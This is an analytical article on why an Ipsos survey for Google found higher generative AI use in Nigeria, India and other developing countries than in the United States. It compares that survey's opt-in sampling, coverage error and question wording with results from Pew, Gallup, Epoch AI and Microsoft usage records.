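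The 2024 survey gives a similar result. Ipsos put AI use at 70% in Nigeria that year, and about 44% of Nigerian adults used mobile internet. If nobody without mobile internet used AI, the national rate was about 31%, compared with 29% in the United States.

### Why the published margins don't cover this problem

Ipsos gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points for the United States. This covers only the error that comes from interviewing a random sample instead of everyone. About 95% of such samples would give a result within 3.2 points of the one Ipsos would get by interviewing everyone in the same way.

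A margin of error in this sense requires a random sample, and Ipsos acknowledges that the term does not apply to its opt-in surveys. It gives a credibility interval of 3.8 points for the other countries, which is the range in which the true figure probably lies, given the answers and a statistical model. The model treats the weighted respondents much like a random sample, so the interval's reliability depends on how well that assumption holds.

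Ipsos widens the interval from 3.8 to 5.3 points to allow for weighting. Weighting makes some people count more than others, so the result depends on fewer of them and is less precise. Ipsos puts this loss of precision, called the design effect, at 1.5. Statisticians usually multiply the interval by the square root of the design effect, which would give 4.7 points. Ipsos seems to have added 1.5 to 3.8 instead, which gives a slightly more cautious figure. But it reports only one design effect for all 20 countries, so the uncertainty may be larger in Nigeria, where weighting changed the 2024 result most.

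Combining the intervals of 5.3 points for Nigeria and 3.2 for the United States gives about 6 points either way for the 44-point gap, or a range of 38 to 50 points. This calculation covers only random variation in who was sampled. Ipsos notes that surveys are also subject to "coverage error", which arises when part of the population has no chance of taking part, as is the case for about half of all adults in Nigeria. Interviewing 100,000 Nigerians online instead of 1,000 would shrink Nigeria's interval to a fraction of a point but would not reduce the coverage error.

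### How accurate are opt-in samples?

Even where nearly everyone is online, opt-in samples tend to be less accurate than probability samples. Ipsos's memo defending KnowledgePanel describes a 2011 American study by Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues, who put the same questions to two probability samples and seven opt-in samples. They compared the results with reliable figures on matters such as household size, health, and whether people had a passport or driving licence. The opt-in samples were less accurate, differed more from one another, and remained biased after weighting. A later study with six opt-in samples had similar results.

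Ipsos has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to KnowledgePanel. But it also sells opt-in surveys, and most of the survey it carried out for Google was opt-in, so it gains little from exaggerating the faults of that method.

The same memo describes a bias that could affect estimates of AI use. In a 2011 study, DiSogra and colleagues found that members of opt-in panels were more likely to agree with statements such as "I usually try new products before other people do". Generative AI was a new product for most people in 2025, so a sample with too many early adopters would overstate its use. Ipsos has developed a correction for this bias when it mixes opt-in respondents with KnowledgePanel members. It also adjusts for how much time people spend online and how often they express opinions there. Ipsos lists no such correction in its account of the Google survey.

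Early adopters may also help explain why the United States came last. It was the only country with a probability sample, so this bias should affect its figure less than those of the other 20 countries. Some of Canada's 12-point lead over the United States on question 4 could come from how Ipsos found its respondents. The studies in the memo compared American samples, so they don't show how large the bias is in Canada, let alone in Nigeria.

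Ipsos is more explicit about who answers in its AI Monitor, an annual survey of attitudes to AI that covered 32 countries in 2026. In the Indian results, Ipsos (2026) refers repeatedly to "Urban Indians", and Suresh Ramalingam, who heads Ipsos in India, said that the views were those of a more urban and "higher socio economic class". The release on the Google survey has no such caveat about India or Nigeria, and says that Ipsos adjusts the respondents to be representative of each country's population. The two surveys may not have used the same panels, but a survey in English of Indians who are online is unlikely to reach many poor villagers.

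### What an online sample can show

An online sample is still useful for studying people who are able to use AI. A company deciding whether to offer a chatbot in Nigeria needs to know what its potential customers do, and people without internet access are not yet among them. Online surveys are also much cheaper than door-to-door interviews, so it is practical to ask the same 35 questions in 21 countries. Telephone surveys can reach people who have a phone but no internet access. The United Nations Development Programme used one to interview 1,000 Nigerians about AI, according to its *2025 AI Survey Methodology* (2025).

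The gap between the two countries remains wide among people who are online. If a tenth of American adults were offline and none of them used generative AI, the rate among online Americans would be 44%, still 40 points below the Nigerian figure. Early adopters in the Nigerian sample could account for some of that gap, but they would have to be extremely overrepresented to account for all of it. The survey is therefore good evidence that online Nigerians are more likely than online Americans to use generative AI. Google's West African office went further and applied the percentages to "Nigerian adults", about half of whom could not have taken part.

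## How many Americans use AI by other measures?

Surveys of Americans in 2025 and 2026 put AI use at 8% to 65%, depending on how pollsters defined use and how recent it had to be. In Google's survey with Ipsos, which counted occasional users, 40% of Americans said they had used generative AI in the past year. Most other surveys that counted occasional users found a higher share.

Pew Research Center asked the question closest to the Google survey's question 4. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% of adults "ever use" an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Pew surveyed 5,119 members of its panel between 17 and 23 February 2026. It recruits panel members at random, as Ipsos does for KnowledgePanel.

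Growth in AI use explains part of the 9-point difference, because the Google survey took place more than four months before Pew's. Pew's figure was 33% in August 2024, and steady growth from there to 49% would put it at about 45% at the start of October 2025. The true figure may be slightly lower, because in 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot. Someone who had tried one once counted as a user then, but might say no when asked whether they "ever use" one.

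Some of the remaining difference comes from the answer options. Pew's respondents could only say yes or no, while question 4 of the Google survey also offered "not sure", which 7% of Americans chose. If half of them had said yes, the Google figure would have been 43% or 44% instead of 40%, close to Pew's estimate for the same time.

### The same panel, five months later

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has commissioned surveys from the same KnowledgePanel that Ipsos used for Google. Because the sampling method is the same, any difference in the results should come from wording, date or chance. In early March 2026, Ipsos (2026) showed 2,021 members a list of AI services and asked which ones they had used in the past week. Half had used at least one; 31% had used ChatGPT and 21% had used Gemini.

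Everyone who used AI in the past week also used it in the past year, so a weekly figure should be lower than a yearly one. Here the weekly figure was 10 points higher. Chance accounts for only about 4 points either way, and growth at the pace Pew measured would add 4 or 5 points in five months. The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions' wording, which must also have offset the effect of asking about a shorter period.

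A list of names probably reminds people of tools they would otherwise forget or not count. An accountant who uses Copilot inside Excel may not think of it as a generative AI tool, but will recognise the name.

When the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked Americans in November 2025 how often they used AI tools, 38.9% said at least once or twice a week, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). When it asked about particular services at around the same time, about 57% said they had used at least one in the past week (59.8% of men and 54.4% of women). Blue Rose weighted both results to match registered voters, so the 18-point difference comes mostly from the difference in the questions.

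Lists can also inflate the figures if people tick boxes carelessly. To guard against this, the October 2026 survey described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) included an invented service in its list, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to have used it.

### AI that people may not notice

The term "AI tool" is vaguer than "chatbot", and many Americans are unsure what it covers. On question 3 of the Google survey, which gave no examples, 54% said they had used an AI tool or application, 29% said they had not and 16% were not sure. Among those who gave a definite answer, 65% said yes. If the unsure respondents were like the others, the same share of all Americans had used something they would call AI, compared with the 40% who said yes to question 4.

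Two other polls also found higher use when they asked about AI in general. From 7 to 9 November 2025, NORC (2026), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults how often they used AI for personal activities. Of these, 38% said never, which leaves about 62% who used it at least occasionally. *So far, only one-third of Americans have ever used AI for work* (Edwards, 2025) reported in July 2025 that 60% of adults in an earlier poll by the Associated Press and NORC had used AI to search for information.

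Many of these searchers may have only read the AI summary that Google now places above its search results. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries and another 10% were not sure. By December 2026, 77% came across them at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026).

Search summaries also contributed to the 50% in the March survey. Ipsos asked Gemini users how they had reached it, and 47% said they had seen an AI answer at the top of Google's results, while 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself. If the same share holds for all Gemini users, about 10% of adults had seen these summaries. This estimate is rough because only 264 people answered the question. Many of them had probably used a chatbot as well, so the summaries probably added less than 10 points to the 50%.

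A comparison with Pew's figures suggests that some people count reading a summary as using Gemini only when a pollster prompts them. In February, 44% of adults told Pew they used ChatGPT at all, while 31% told Ipsos in March that they had used it in the past week. For Gemini, the two figures were almost the same, at 24% for Pew and 21% for Ipsos.

Whether reading an AI-written search summary is "using generative AI" depends on the definition. Google's software writes the text in response to a person's query, but the person may only have wanted a list of websites. If reading summaries counts, American use was at least 60% in February 2026. The Google survey's question 4 probably missed many of these readers, in the United States and elsewhere, because its examples were chatbots and tools for making images, video or audio.

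People also notice a lot of AI other than chatbots. Pew found that 51% of Americans say they interact with AI at least once a day, but only 24% use a chatbot daily. Some people who interact with AI daily but not with a chatbot may be thinking of search summaries, or of smart speakers, which 35% of adults own. These answers leave out AI that people don't recognise. Even after Pew explained that some smart thermostats use AI to learn a household's heating habits, 4% of owners were not sure whether theirs did.

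### Daily and weekly use

Estimates of daily use also differ widely. Pew's estimate for February 2026 was 24%, while in Ipsos's March survey 8% of adults had used an AI service on six or seven days of the past week. The surveys were about two weeks apart, so growth cannot explain the difference.

Pew asked people about their usual habits, while Ipsos asked them to count the days on which they used AI. An office worker who uses Copilot from Monday to Friday might tell Pew "about once a day", but Ipsos would put that worker in the group that used AI on two to five days, which made up about a quarter of all adults. NORC also asked about habits, and its figure of 21% for daily personal use in November 2025 is close to Pew's.

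Many weekly users do little with AI. A third of those in the March survey had used it on only one day, and 62% had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day.

Edelman reported in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August 2026. Epoch AI changed the survey's top answer to "5 or more days" in October, so later figures will include people who use AI only from Monday to Friday and will not be directly comparable.

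Ipsos found a smaller rise in its Consumer Tracker. Among people who said they were familiar with AI tools, the share who use them "often" went from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in 2026. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page from August 2026, gives the 24% as a share of all Americans, which makes frequent use look more common than it is.

### Use at work and in households

Surveys of workers leave out a large part of the population, since only 59% of adults in Pew's survey worked for pay. In June 2026, Love reported in *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* that half of the workforce used AI. If that share holds for everyone who works for pay, about 30% of all adults are workers who use AI.

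Question wording also affects estimates of AI use at work. In February 2026, 38% of working adults told Pew that they used chatbots for tasks at work. Four months earlier, Pew had reported that about one in five workers used AI on the job, according to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*. Overall chatbot use grew much more slowly, so most of the apparent jump is probably due to Pew asking a different question.

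In a Census Bureau survey conducted from 16 to 25 June 2025, 57% of respondents said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* introduces this as the share of Americans who have used AI, but respondents who had never used it could answer yes if someone else in their household had.

### Would volunteers have given a higher figure?

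Ipsos used a random sample only in the United States. Epoch AI's two polls on weekly use give a rough idea of how much higher the American figure would have been if Ipsos had surveyed volunteers there instead. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) describes the Blue Rose poll as an online survey of 5,660 adults and doesn't mention random recruitment, so the respondents were most likely volunteers.

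About 57% of the opt-in sample had used an AI service in the past week, compared with 50% of the random sample three months later. At the growth rate in Pew's surveys, the later figure should have been about 3 points higher, not lower, which suggests that using an opt-in sample raised the result by about 10 points.

The comparison is rough because the lists of services may have differed and Blue Rose weighted its results to registered voters instead of all adults. Voters are older on average, and older people use AI less, which would tend to hide part of the effect.

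Adding 7 to 10 points to the American 40% gives 47% to 50%. That would put the United States ahead of Japan (42%) and level with or slightly ahead of Germany (47%). Its last place in the survey may therefore result from how Ipsos found its respondents. The gap with Nigeria would shrink from 44 points to between 34 and 37, so the sampling method in the United States explains only a small part of it.

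### American use in late 2025 and in 2026

The table lists the main estimates by date. *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (Edison Research at SSRS, 2026) reports one of them, from a survey of a different national panel. PPC Land (2026) gives the survey's dates and sample sizes.

| Source | Date | Respondents | What counted as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
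| USAFacts, from Census Bureau data | June 2025 | Adults, answering for their household | AI | Past two months | 57% |
| Ipsos for Google, question 4 | September–October 2025 | About 1,000 | Generative AI tools | Past year | 40% |
| Ipsos for Google, question 3 | September–October 2025 | About 1,000 | An AI tool or application | Past year | 54% |
| NORC | November 2025 | 1,090 | AI for personal activities | Any | 62% |
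| Epoch AI with Blue Rose | November–December 2025 | 5,660 | Named AI services | Past week | About 57% |
| Edison Research at SSRS | February 2026 | 991 | Any AI platform | Past week | 52% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 5,119 | Chatbots | Any | 49% |
| Ipsos for Epoch AI | March 2026 | 2,021 | Named AI services | Past week | 50% |
| Edison Research at SSRS | May 2026 | 1,030 | Any AI platform | Past week | 65% |

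The best estimate for late 2025 is that 40% to 50% of American adults had knowingly used a chatbot or similar tool in the past year. Probably 54% to 65% had used something they recognised as AI, including search summaries.

The Google survey's 40% is at the bottom of the narrower range. If the American figure was really 45%, about 54% of Nigerian adults would have to be online for Nigeria as a whole to match it, and if it was 50%, about 60% would. The best estimate is that 49% are online. A longer list of services in the question might also have raised the Nigerian figure, but by less, since 84% of Nigerian respondents had already said yes.

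American use seems to have grown much faster in 2026. The rise from 52% to 65% between February and May is larger than chance would explain, but with about 1,000 people in each survey, the true increase could be from 8 to 18 points. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) also reported that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week. Its survey ran on the same days in May as Edison's, so the two may share respondents and are best treated as one estimate.

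Rainie and Anderson compare their 65% with 52% in early 2025, but Edison measured the same 52% a year later. Weekly use probably didn't stay the same during that year, because the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in Pew's surveys over the same period. The earlier 52% probably came from a different question. Edison's comparison is more reliable, and by that measure about 65% of American adults used AI weekly in May 2026.

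## Do surveys of whole populations find more AI use in poorer countries?

Surveys of whole populations mostly find less AI use in poorer countries. Gallup's 2026 survey for Microsoft, which included people who are offline, found that 29% of adults in seven rich Western countries used AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30 countries. The Google survey found the opposite, with an average of 28% of respondents in developing countries saying they used AI a lot, compared with 18% in high-income countries. But Gallup found that daily use in China was 35%, above the Western average, and Brazil, Mexico and Argentina have so few people offline that counting them would not alone erase those countries' lead over the United States in the Google survey.

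### How Gallup asked about AI

The questions are part of the World Poll, Gallup's annual international survey, which will cover more than 140 countries in 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported the first results, from 37 countries. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). For the World Poll, Gallup normally draws random samples of people aged 15 and over and interviews them by telephone or in person, so people without internet access can take part. The results from Malawi fit that method, since an online survey could hardly have found that only 12% of adults there knew of AI tools.

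Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans called any AI "ChatGPT". Defining AI abstractly, as computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. The final questionnaire therefore describes common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, and answering questions) and names tools, with different examples in each country.

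Gallup's question is close to question 4 of the Google survey, which also named products. Gallup used local examples, which probably prompt more people to remember using AI, because a Chinese respondent may know DeepSeek but not Claude. Gallup also asked whether people had ever used AI, while Ipsos asked about the past twelve months. Both differences should make Gallup's figures higher than Ipsos's, so the wording is unlikely to explain why Gallup found low use in poorer countries.

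Gallup could, however, undercount AI users, because it first asks whether people have heard of AI, and those who haven't skip the questions about use. Someone who uses the assistant in WhatsApp but doesn't recognize the term "AI" would count as a non-user. Such mistakes are probably more common where few people know the term.

Gallup also defines a daily user differently depending on employment. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that an employed person qualifies by using AI every day either for work or for personal reasons, and an unemployed person by using it every day. This could slightly raise the measured rate of daily use in countries where more people have jobs that involve a computer.

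### Use in the first 37 countries

*Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the median country, 81% of adults knew of AI tools and 43% had ever used one. In Singapore, 96% knew of them, 79% had used them and 46% used them daily. In Malawi, the figures were 12%, 3% and 1%.

Gault described the 43% as daily users, which can't be right, because Singapore had the highest daily use of any country and reached only 46%. ABC Color's *Un estudio global revela que la mayoría aún no usa IA* (2026) reported that 57% had never used AI, which suggests that the 43% are people who have ever used it. But the article's headline, that most people don't use AI yet, doesn't follow from a median across countries, because that gives Malta the same weight as China.

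Malawi is a low-income country, and the Google survey included none. Two obstacles seem to limit AI use there. Few Malawians have heard of AI, and only a quarter of those who have heard of it have tried it, compared with 82% in Singapore. If Malawians who know of AI tried it as often as Singaporeans do, use would rise from 3% to about 10%. If instead 96% of Malawians knew of AI and a quarter of them tried it, use would reach 24%. Lack of awareness therefore seems to be the larger obstacle, although people who have not heard of AI are probably also the least likely to have a smartphone.

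The seven rich Western countries are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Malta. The other 30 include Singapore and Israel, which are also rich, as well as Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Vietnam, so daily use in the developing countries alone is probably below 17%. Antipov calls the 29% and the 17% averages, but also calls the medians averages. If the 17% is a simple average, it falls to about 15% without Singapore and China.

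China is the clearest exception. The World Bank classes it as upper-middle-income, so it counts as a developing country, and its 35% is 6 points above Canada's, more than the 4 or 5 points that chance could produce in samples of this size. The Google survey did not cover China, so its average for developing countries left out one of the strongest cases for its headline.

The first results also lack data from several countries. Begeek lists India, Australia and Malaysia as missing, and Diego-Rosell told Gault that results from Germany and France were not yet available. India matters most because it is the world's most populous country and had the third-highest AI use in the Google survey. The medians could change considerably as Gallup adds about a hundred more countries.

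### How many people have heard of AI?

People can't knowingly use AI if they have never heard of it, so awareness sets an upper limit on the use that surveys measure. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and used in-person interviews in Nigeria, Kenya, India, Brazil and several others. A median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing.

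Pew Research Center (2025) found that India and Kenya were the only two of 25 countries where fewer than half of people had heard even a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot was lowest in Kenya, at 12%, and highest in Japan, at 53%. The share of Japanese who had heard a lot was larger than the share of Indians who had heard anything, yet India's rate of AI use in the Google survey was twice Japan's.

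If half of Indian adults had heard of AI, 80% of them would have had to try it for national use to reach 40%, the American figure in the Google survey. In Singapore, about that share of people who had heard of AI had tried it. Gallup's two medians suggest that the typical share was a little over half, which would put Indian use at about 27%. This is a rough upper estimate, since fewer than half of Indian adults had heard of AI.

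*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported that awareness had grown in a later survey of 37 countries, and some of that growth may have come before the Google survey in the autumn of 2025. But if Indians who knew of AI had tried it at the typical rate, about 75% of Indians would have had to know of it for the country to match the American 40%. To reach the Google survey's 83%, at least 83% would have had to know of it, even if all of them had tried it.

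Countries where more people have heard about AI don't always use it more. In France, 52% of people had heard a lot about AI, compared with 30% in Spain, but the Google survey found higher use in Spain (64%) than in France (51%). People can hear a lot about AI from the news without using a chatbot. The awareness figures are good evidence against very high use in India, but they can't show which of two countries uses AI more when awareness is high in both.

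Kenya shows how much the choice of population matters. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that almost all online adults there had used an AI tool in the past month, while another major report put Kenyan use at 8.7%. The first figure cannot describe the whole country unless awareness roughly doubled in little more than a year. If lack of internet access explained the whole difference, only about 9% of Kenyans would be online, and the true share is far higher. The rest of the difference must come from who answers online surveys and how the two reports count use.

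### Where the order of countries changes

The table compares question 4 of the Google survey with results from surveys that include people offline. The surveys asked different questions, so the columns can be used to compare the order of countries but not to subtract one figure from another.

| Country | Used generative AI in the past year, Google survey | Result from a survey that includes people offline | Source |
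|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 84% | No more than 46% used AI daily in 2026 | Derived from Begeek and Antipov |
| India | 83% | Fewer than half had heard even a little about AI in 2025 | Pew Research Center |
| Singapore | 71% | 79% had ever used AI and 46% used it daily in 2026 | Antipov |
| Spain | 64% | 30% had heard a lot about AI in 2025 | Pew Research Center |
| Ireland, United Kingdom and United States | 62%, 56% and 40% | 29% used AI daily in 2026, on average across seven Western countries that include these three | Antipov |
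| Canada | 52% | 29% used AI daily in 2026 | Begeek |
| France | 51% | 52% had heard a lot about AI in 2025 | Pew Research Center |
| Japan | 42% | 53% had heard a lot about AI in 2025 | Pew Research Center |

Singapore is a useful check on the two methods because nearly everyone there is online. Its figure rose from 71% in the Google survey to 79% in Gallup's, as expected given Gallup's later date and broader period. There is no sign that Gallup's method generally produces low figures.

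Singapore ranked first for daily use among the 37 countries, which included Nigeria, so Nigeria's daily use can't have been higher than Singapore's 46%. In the Google survey, by contrast, 39% of Nigerians and 21% of Singaporeans said they used AI a lot. Singapore is also ahead on any use, at 79%, compared with about 41% of all Nigerian adults on the simplest estimate. That estimate would move Nigeria from second place in the Google survey to roughly level with Japan and the United States at the bottom.

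It is harder to tell whether Nigerians are more likely than Americans to use AI daily. About 59% of online Nigerian adults would have to be daily users for the share among all Nigerian adults to match the Western average of 29%. Among Nigerian respondents, 39% said they use AI a lot. If the same share of all online Nigerian adults do, they make up 19% of all Nigerian adults, which is still about twice the 9% of Americans who gave that answer. But "a lot" is a poor guide to daily use, since far more Singaporeans were daily users in 2026 than had said they used AI a lot a few months earlier.

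India's lead over the United States would probably disappear if the whole population were surveyed. Even among the young, better-off city-dwellers in Google and Kantar's study from late 2024, only 31% had used a generative AI tool. For India to have matched the 29% that Ipsos found in the United States at the time, older, poorer and rural Indians would have had to use AI almost as much as this group.

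### Which developing countries could stay ahead?

The table shows what share of adults would have to be online in each of the other four developing countries in the Google survey for AI use there to match the United States. The second column uses the published percentages and assumes that nobody offline uses AI. The third is based on stricter assumptions, with 10 points subtracted from each country's figure, the approximate effect of using volunteers in the United States, and the American figure raised to 45%, the middle of the best estimate for late 2025.

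| Country | Share of adults who must be online, published figures | Share of adults who must be online, stricter assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 54% | 70% |
| South Africa | 57% | 75% |
| Mexico | 61% | 80% |
| Argentina | 62% | 82% |

Well over 62% of adults are online in all four countries, so counting people without internet access would not by itself reverse the order. Under the stricter assumptions, Brazil and Argentina probably stay ahead, while Mexico and South Africa are close to the threshold.

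The Indian results suggest that a 10-point correction may be too small, because Ipsos's 2024 figure for India was 38 points higher than Google and Kantar's. A 38-point correction would put all four countries behind the United States. But India is probably an extreme case, because Ipsos interviewed only in English there, as it did in Nigeria and South Africa, and so missed many internet users. The figures for Brazil, Mexico and Argentina don't have that problem, so their lead over the United States is more credible than that of the countries surveyed only in English.

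The United States came last in the Google survey, so a lead over it is also a modest claim. On the published figures, Brazil would need about 78% of its adults online to match the high-income average of 58%, and Argentina and Mexico would need nearly 90%. Mexico and Argentina could therefore be ahead of the United States but behind the typical rich country.

### Differences within developing countries

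The people most likely to know about AI are also the most likely to answer an online survey. Pew Research Center found that young adults, men, people with more education and people who are online almost constantly were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. Pew combined rich and poor countries in these results, but the differences probably matter more where internet access is scarce.

In Nigeria, unequal internet access alone would produce a wide gap in AI use between men and women. According to GSMA, 56% of men and 42% of women were online in 2025. If 84% of the men and women online had used generative AI, the national rates would be 47% for men and 35% for women, with the American average between them. Rural people in low- and middle-income countries are about 25% less likely than urban people to use mobile internet, so by the same reasoning they would be about 25% less likely to use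 AI. Both estimates assume that everyone online is equally likely to use AI. The true gaps are probably wider, because women and rural people who are online may have less time, data or schooling.

Comparing educated people in cities is a fairer test of the headline, because they have similar access in both groups of countries. The Google survey suggests that those in Nigeria use AI more than those elsewhere. Across all 21 countries, 75% of highly educated respondents had used a chatbot, 13 points above the overall figure. If American graduates were also 13 points above their national average, their rate would be about 53%. The rate among educated Nigerians was probably above the 84% for the whole Nigerian sample, since giving more weight to less educated people lowered the country's figure in 2024.

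That is a gap of more than 30 points, and the 10-point effect of using volunteers in the United States would not close it. But if the effect in Nigeria were as large as the 38-point difference in India, the Nigerian figure could be about the same as the American one, or lower.

The evidence suggests that educated city-dwellers use AI less in India than in the United States. The young, better-off Indians in Google and Kantar's study used AI only about as much as American adults in general did in 2024. Young, better-off Americans use it more than other Americans, so they probably also used it more than their Indian counterparts. This comparison is two years old, and use has grown quickly in both countries, but it is still the best available test for India because the study there used a random sample.

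## What do usage records show about rich and poor countries?

Companies' usage records show more AI use in rich countries than in poor ones, the opposite of what the Google survey found. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 28% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 17% of Brazilians, 16% of Indians and 9% of Nigerians. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in conversations with Google's Gemini. A country with 1% more income per person has, on average, about 0.9% more conversations per person.

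These records have large gaps. The Nigerian figure is one of the least reliable because Microsoft has too little data to estimate Nigeria separately from its neighbours.

### How companies turn records into rates

Each kind of record covers a different part of AI use. Microsoft can see which AI sites a Windows computer opens, whichever company runs them, but not what the owner does on a phone. Anthropic and Google can count conversations on any device, but only with their own products. Web-traffic firms estimate the number of visits to a site such as ChatGPT's, so a person who visits ten times is counted ten times.

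Microsoft's per-person rate estimates the share of people who use AI, as a survey does. Rates based on conversations or traffic measure how much people use it, so an American who has fifty conversations a month counts as much as fifty Nigerians who have one each.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates AI use in each country. Microsoft starts with the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It multiplies that share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, then adds phone use, estimated from the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

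Suppose that 40% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and half of working-age people have a computer. Then 20% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones generate as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that the share using AI on a phone is also 20%. Some people use AI on both, and Microsoft estimates their share by multiplying the two figures (20% of 20% is 4%). The final estimate is 20 + 20 − 4, or 36%.

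Only the first of these steps measures AI use directly. Microsoft does not observe AI use on phones, which matters most in countries where few people own a computer.

### Microsoft's estimates

The table compares Microsoft's estimates for five countries with answers to question 4 of the Google survey, which Ipsos ran in the second half of 2025.

| Country | Microsoft, first half of 2025 | Microsoft, second half of 2025 | Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | Google survey, question 4 |
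|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 85% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 40% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 17.1% | 19.1% | 74% |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% | 17.6% | 83% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 84% |

Microsoft has since estimated that American use rose to 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Emirates' figure was probably 73.3%, as the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported. 凤凰网 gives 70.1%, but that is the figure from the previous quarter. It would also have meant a smaller lead over second-placed Singapore than before, whereas Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, reported that the lead had widened.

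Microsoft's estimates of AI use in the second half of 2025 average about 17% across the six developing countries in the Google survey and 38% across the fifteen high-income ones. The survey's averages were 74% and 58%. In Microsoft's estimates, Japan is the only high-income country below at least one of the six developing countries.

The survey and Microsoft's estimates rank rich countries in a fairly similar order. Across the fifteen high-income countries, the rank correlation between them is about 0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are at the top of both rankings and the United States is near the bottom, so the way Ipsos found its respondents is not the only reason American use looks low for a rich country.

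Among the six developing countries, the correlation between the survey's results and Microsoft's estimates is about −0.8. Nigeria and India rank highest in the survey and lowest in Microsoft's estimates. Six countries are too few to prove much, but this pattern would appear if online samples were least representative of the population in countries where the fewest people are online. Microsoft's reliance on data from computers could also contribute.

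### Nigeria's figure is a regional average

Microsoft gives the same estimate, 10.1%, for Nigeria and eleven other West African countries, including Niger, Mali and Ghana. Misra and colleagues pool data from neighbouring countries where Microsoft sees too little traffic for a reliable national figure. Nigeria has more than half of the group's population, so the average may be close to its own rate, but this can't be confirmed from the records.

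Misra and colleagues also estimate AI use among people who are online, by dividing each country's rate of AI use by its share of internet users. For the first half of 2025, the estimates are 22% for Nigeria, 20% for India and 18% for Brazil. The unadjusted American rate was 26%. By this measure, lack of internet access accounts for most of the gap between Nigeria and the United States.

But the calculation can be badly wrong for countries whose usage figure is a regional average. It gives Burundi a rate of 55% among internet users, almost as high as Singapore's 61%, because it divides an average for eight East African countries by Burundi's very low rate of internet access. Nigeria's 22% is less distorted, but it is based on the share of Nigerians of all ages who are online, about 39%. If 49% of working-age Nigerians were online, as the best estimate for adults suggests, the rate would be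 about 18%. Both rates are far below the 84% that Ipsos found among online Nigerians.

Microsoft's estimate for Kenya is 8.7%, which Whitehead contrasted with a survey figure of 97.5% for online adults. Adjusting for internet access raises the estimate only to about 22%, based on data from the first half of 2025.

### Conversations with Claude and Gemini

Anthropic measures how much a country uses Claude relative to its size by dividing the country's share of Claude.ai conversations by its share of working-age people, according to the index's geography page. A result of 1 means that the country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population.

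Relative to their working-age populations, Americans use Claude far more than Indians do. Anthropic's September 2025 report gave India an index of 0.27, which is its share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age people covered. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) puts India's share of use at 7.2%, so its share of those people must have been about 27%. The United States has roughly 220 million people of working age and India roughly 980 million, so the American share was about 6%. Americans accounted for 21.6% of Claude use, which gives the United States an index of about 3.6.

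The same calculation gives Brazil, with 3.7% of Claude use, an index of about 0.9. Anthropic put Nigeria at 0.2, Canada at 2.9 and Singapore at 4.6. The average working-age American therefore used Claude about 18 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian, whereas Microsoft's estimates of the number of users in the two countries differ only by a factor of three. Fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT, and heavy users, such as programmers, probably account for many of its conversations.

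India's share of Claude use had fallen to 5.8% by November 2025, according to Anthropic's brief on India, but was the second largest, behind the United States. Use in India may still have grown, but more slowly than elsewhere.

Google's study is more useful for comparing countries because Iscenko and colleagues tried to correct for Gemini's popularity, using its share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites. They analysed 14.65 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. For most of their comparisons between countries, they used conversations in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search.

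Two countries could each have 100 Gemini conversations per 1,000 people and still differ in total chatbot use. If Gemini has half of the chatbot market in the first country and a fifth in the second, the totals are about 200 and 500 conversations per 1,000 people. Without the adjustment for market share, the two countries would look equal. The adjustment is rough, since people may click on links more often in one chatbot than in another.

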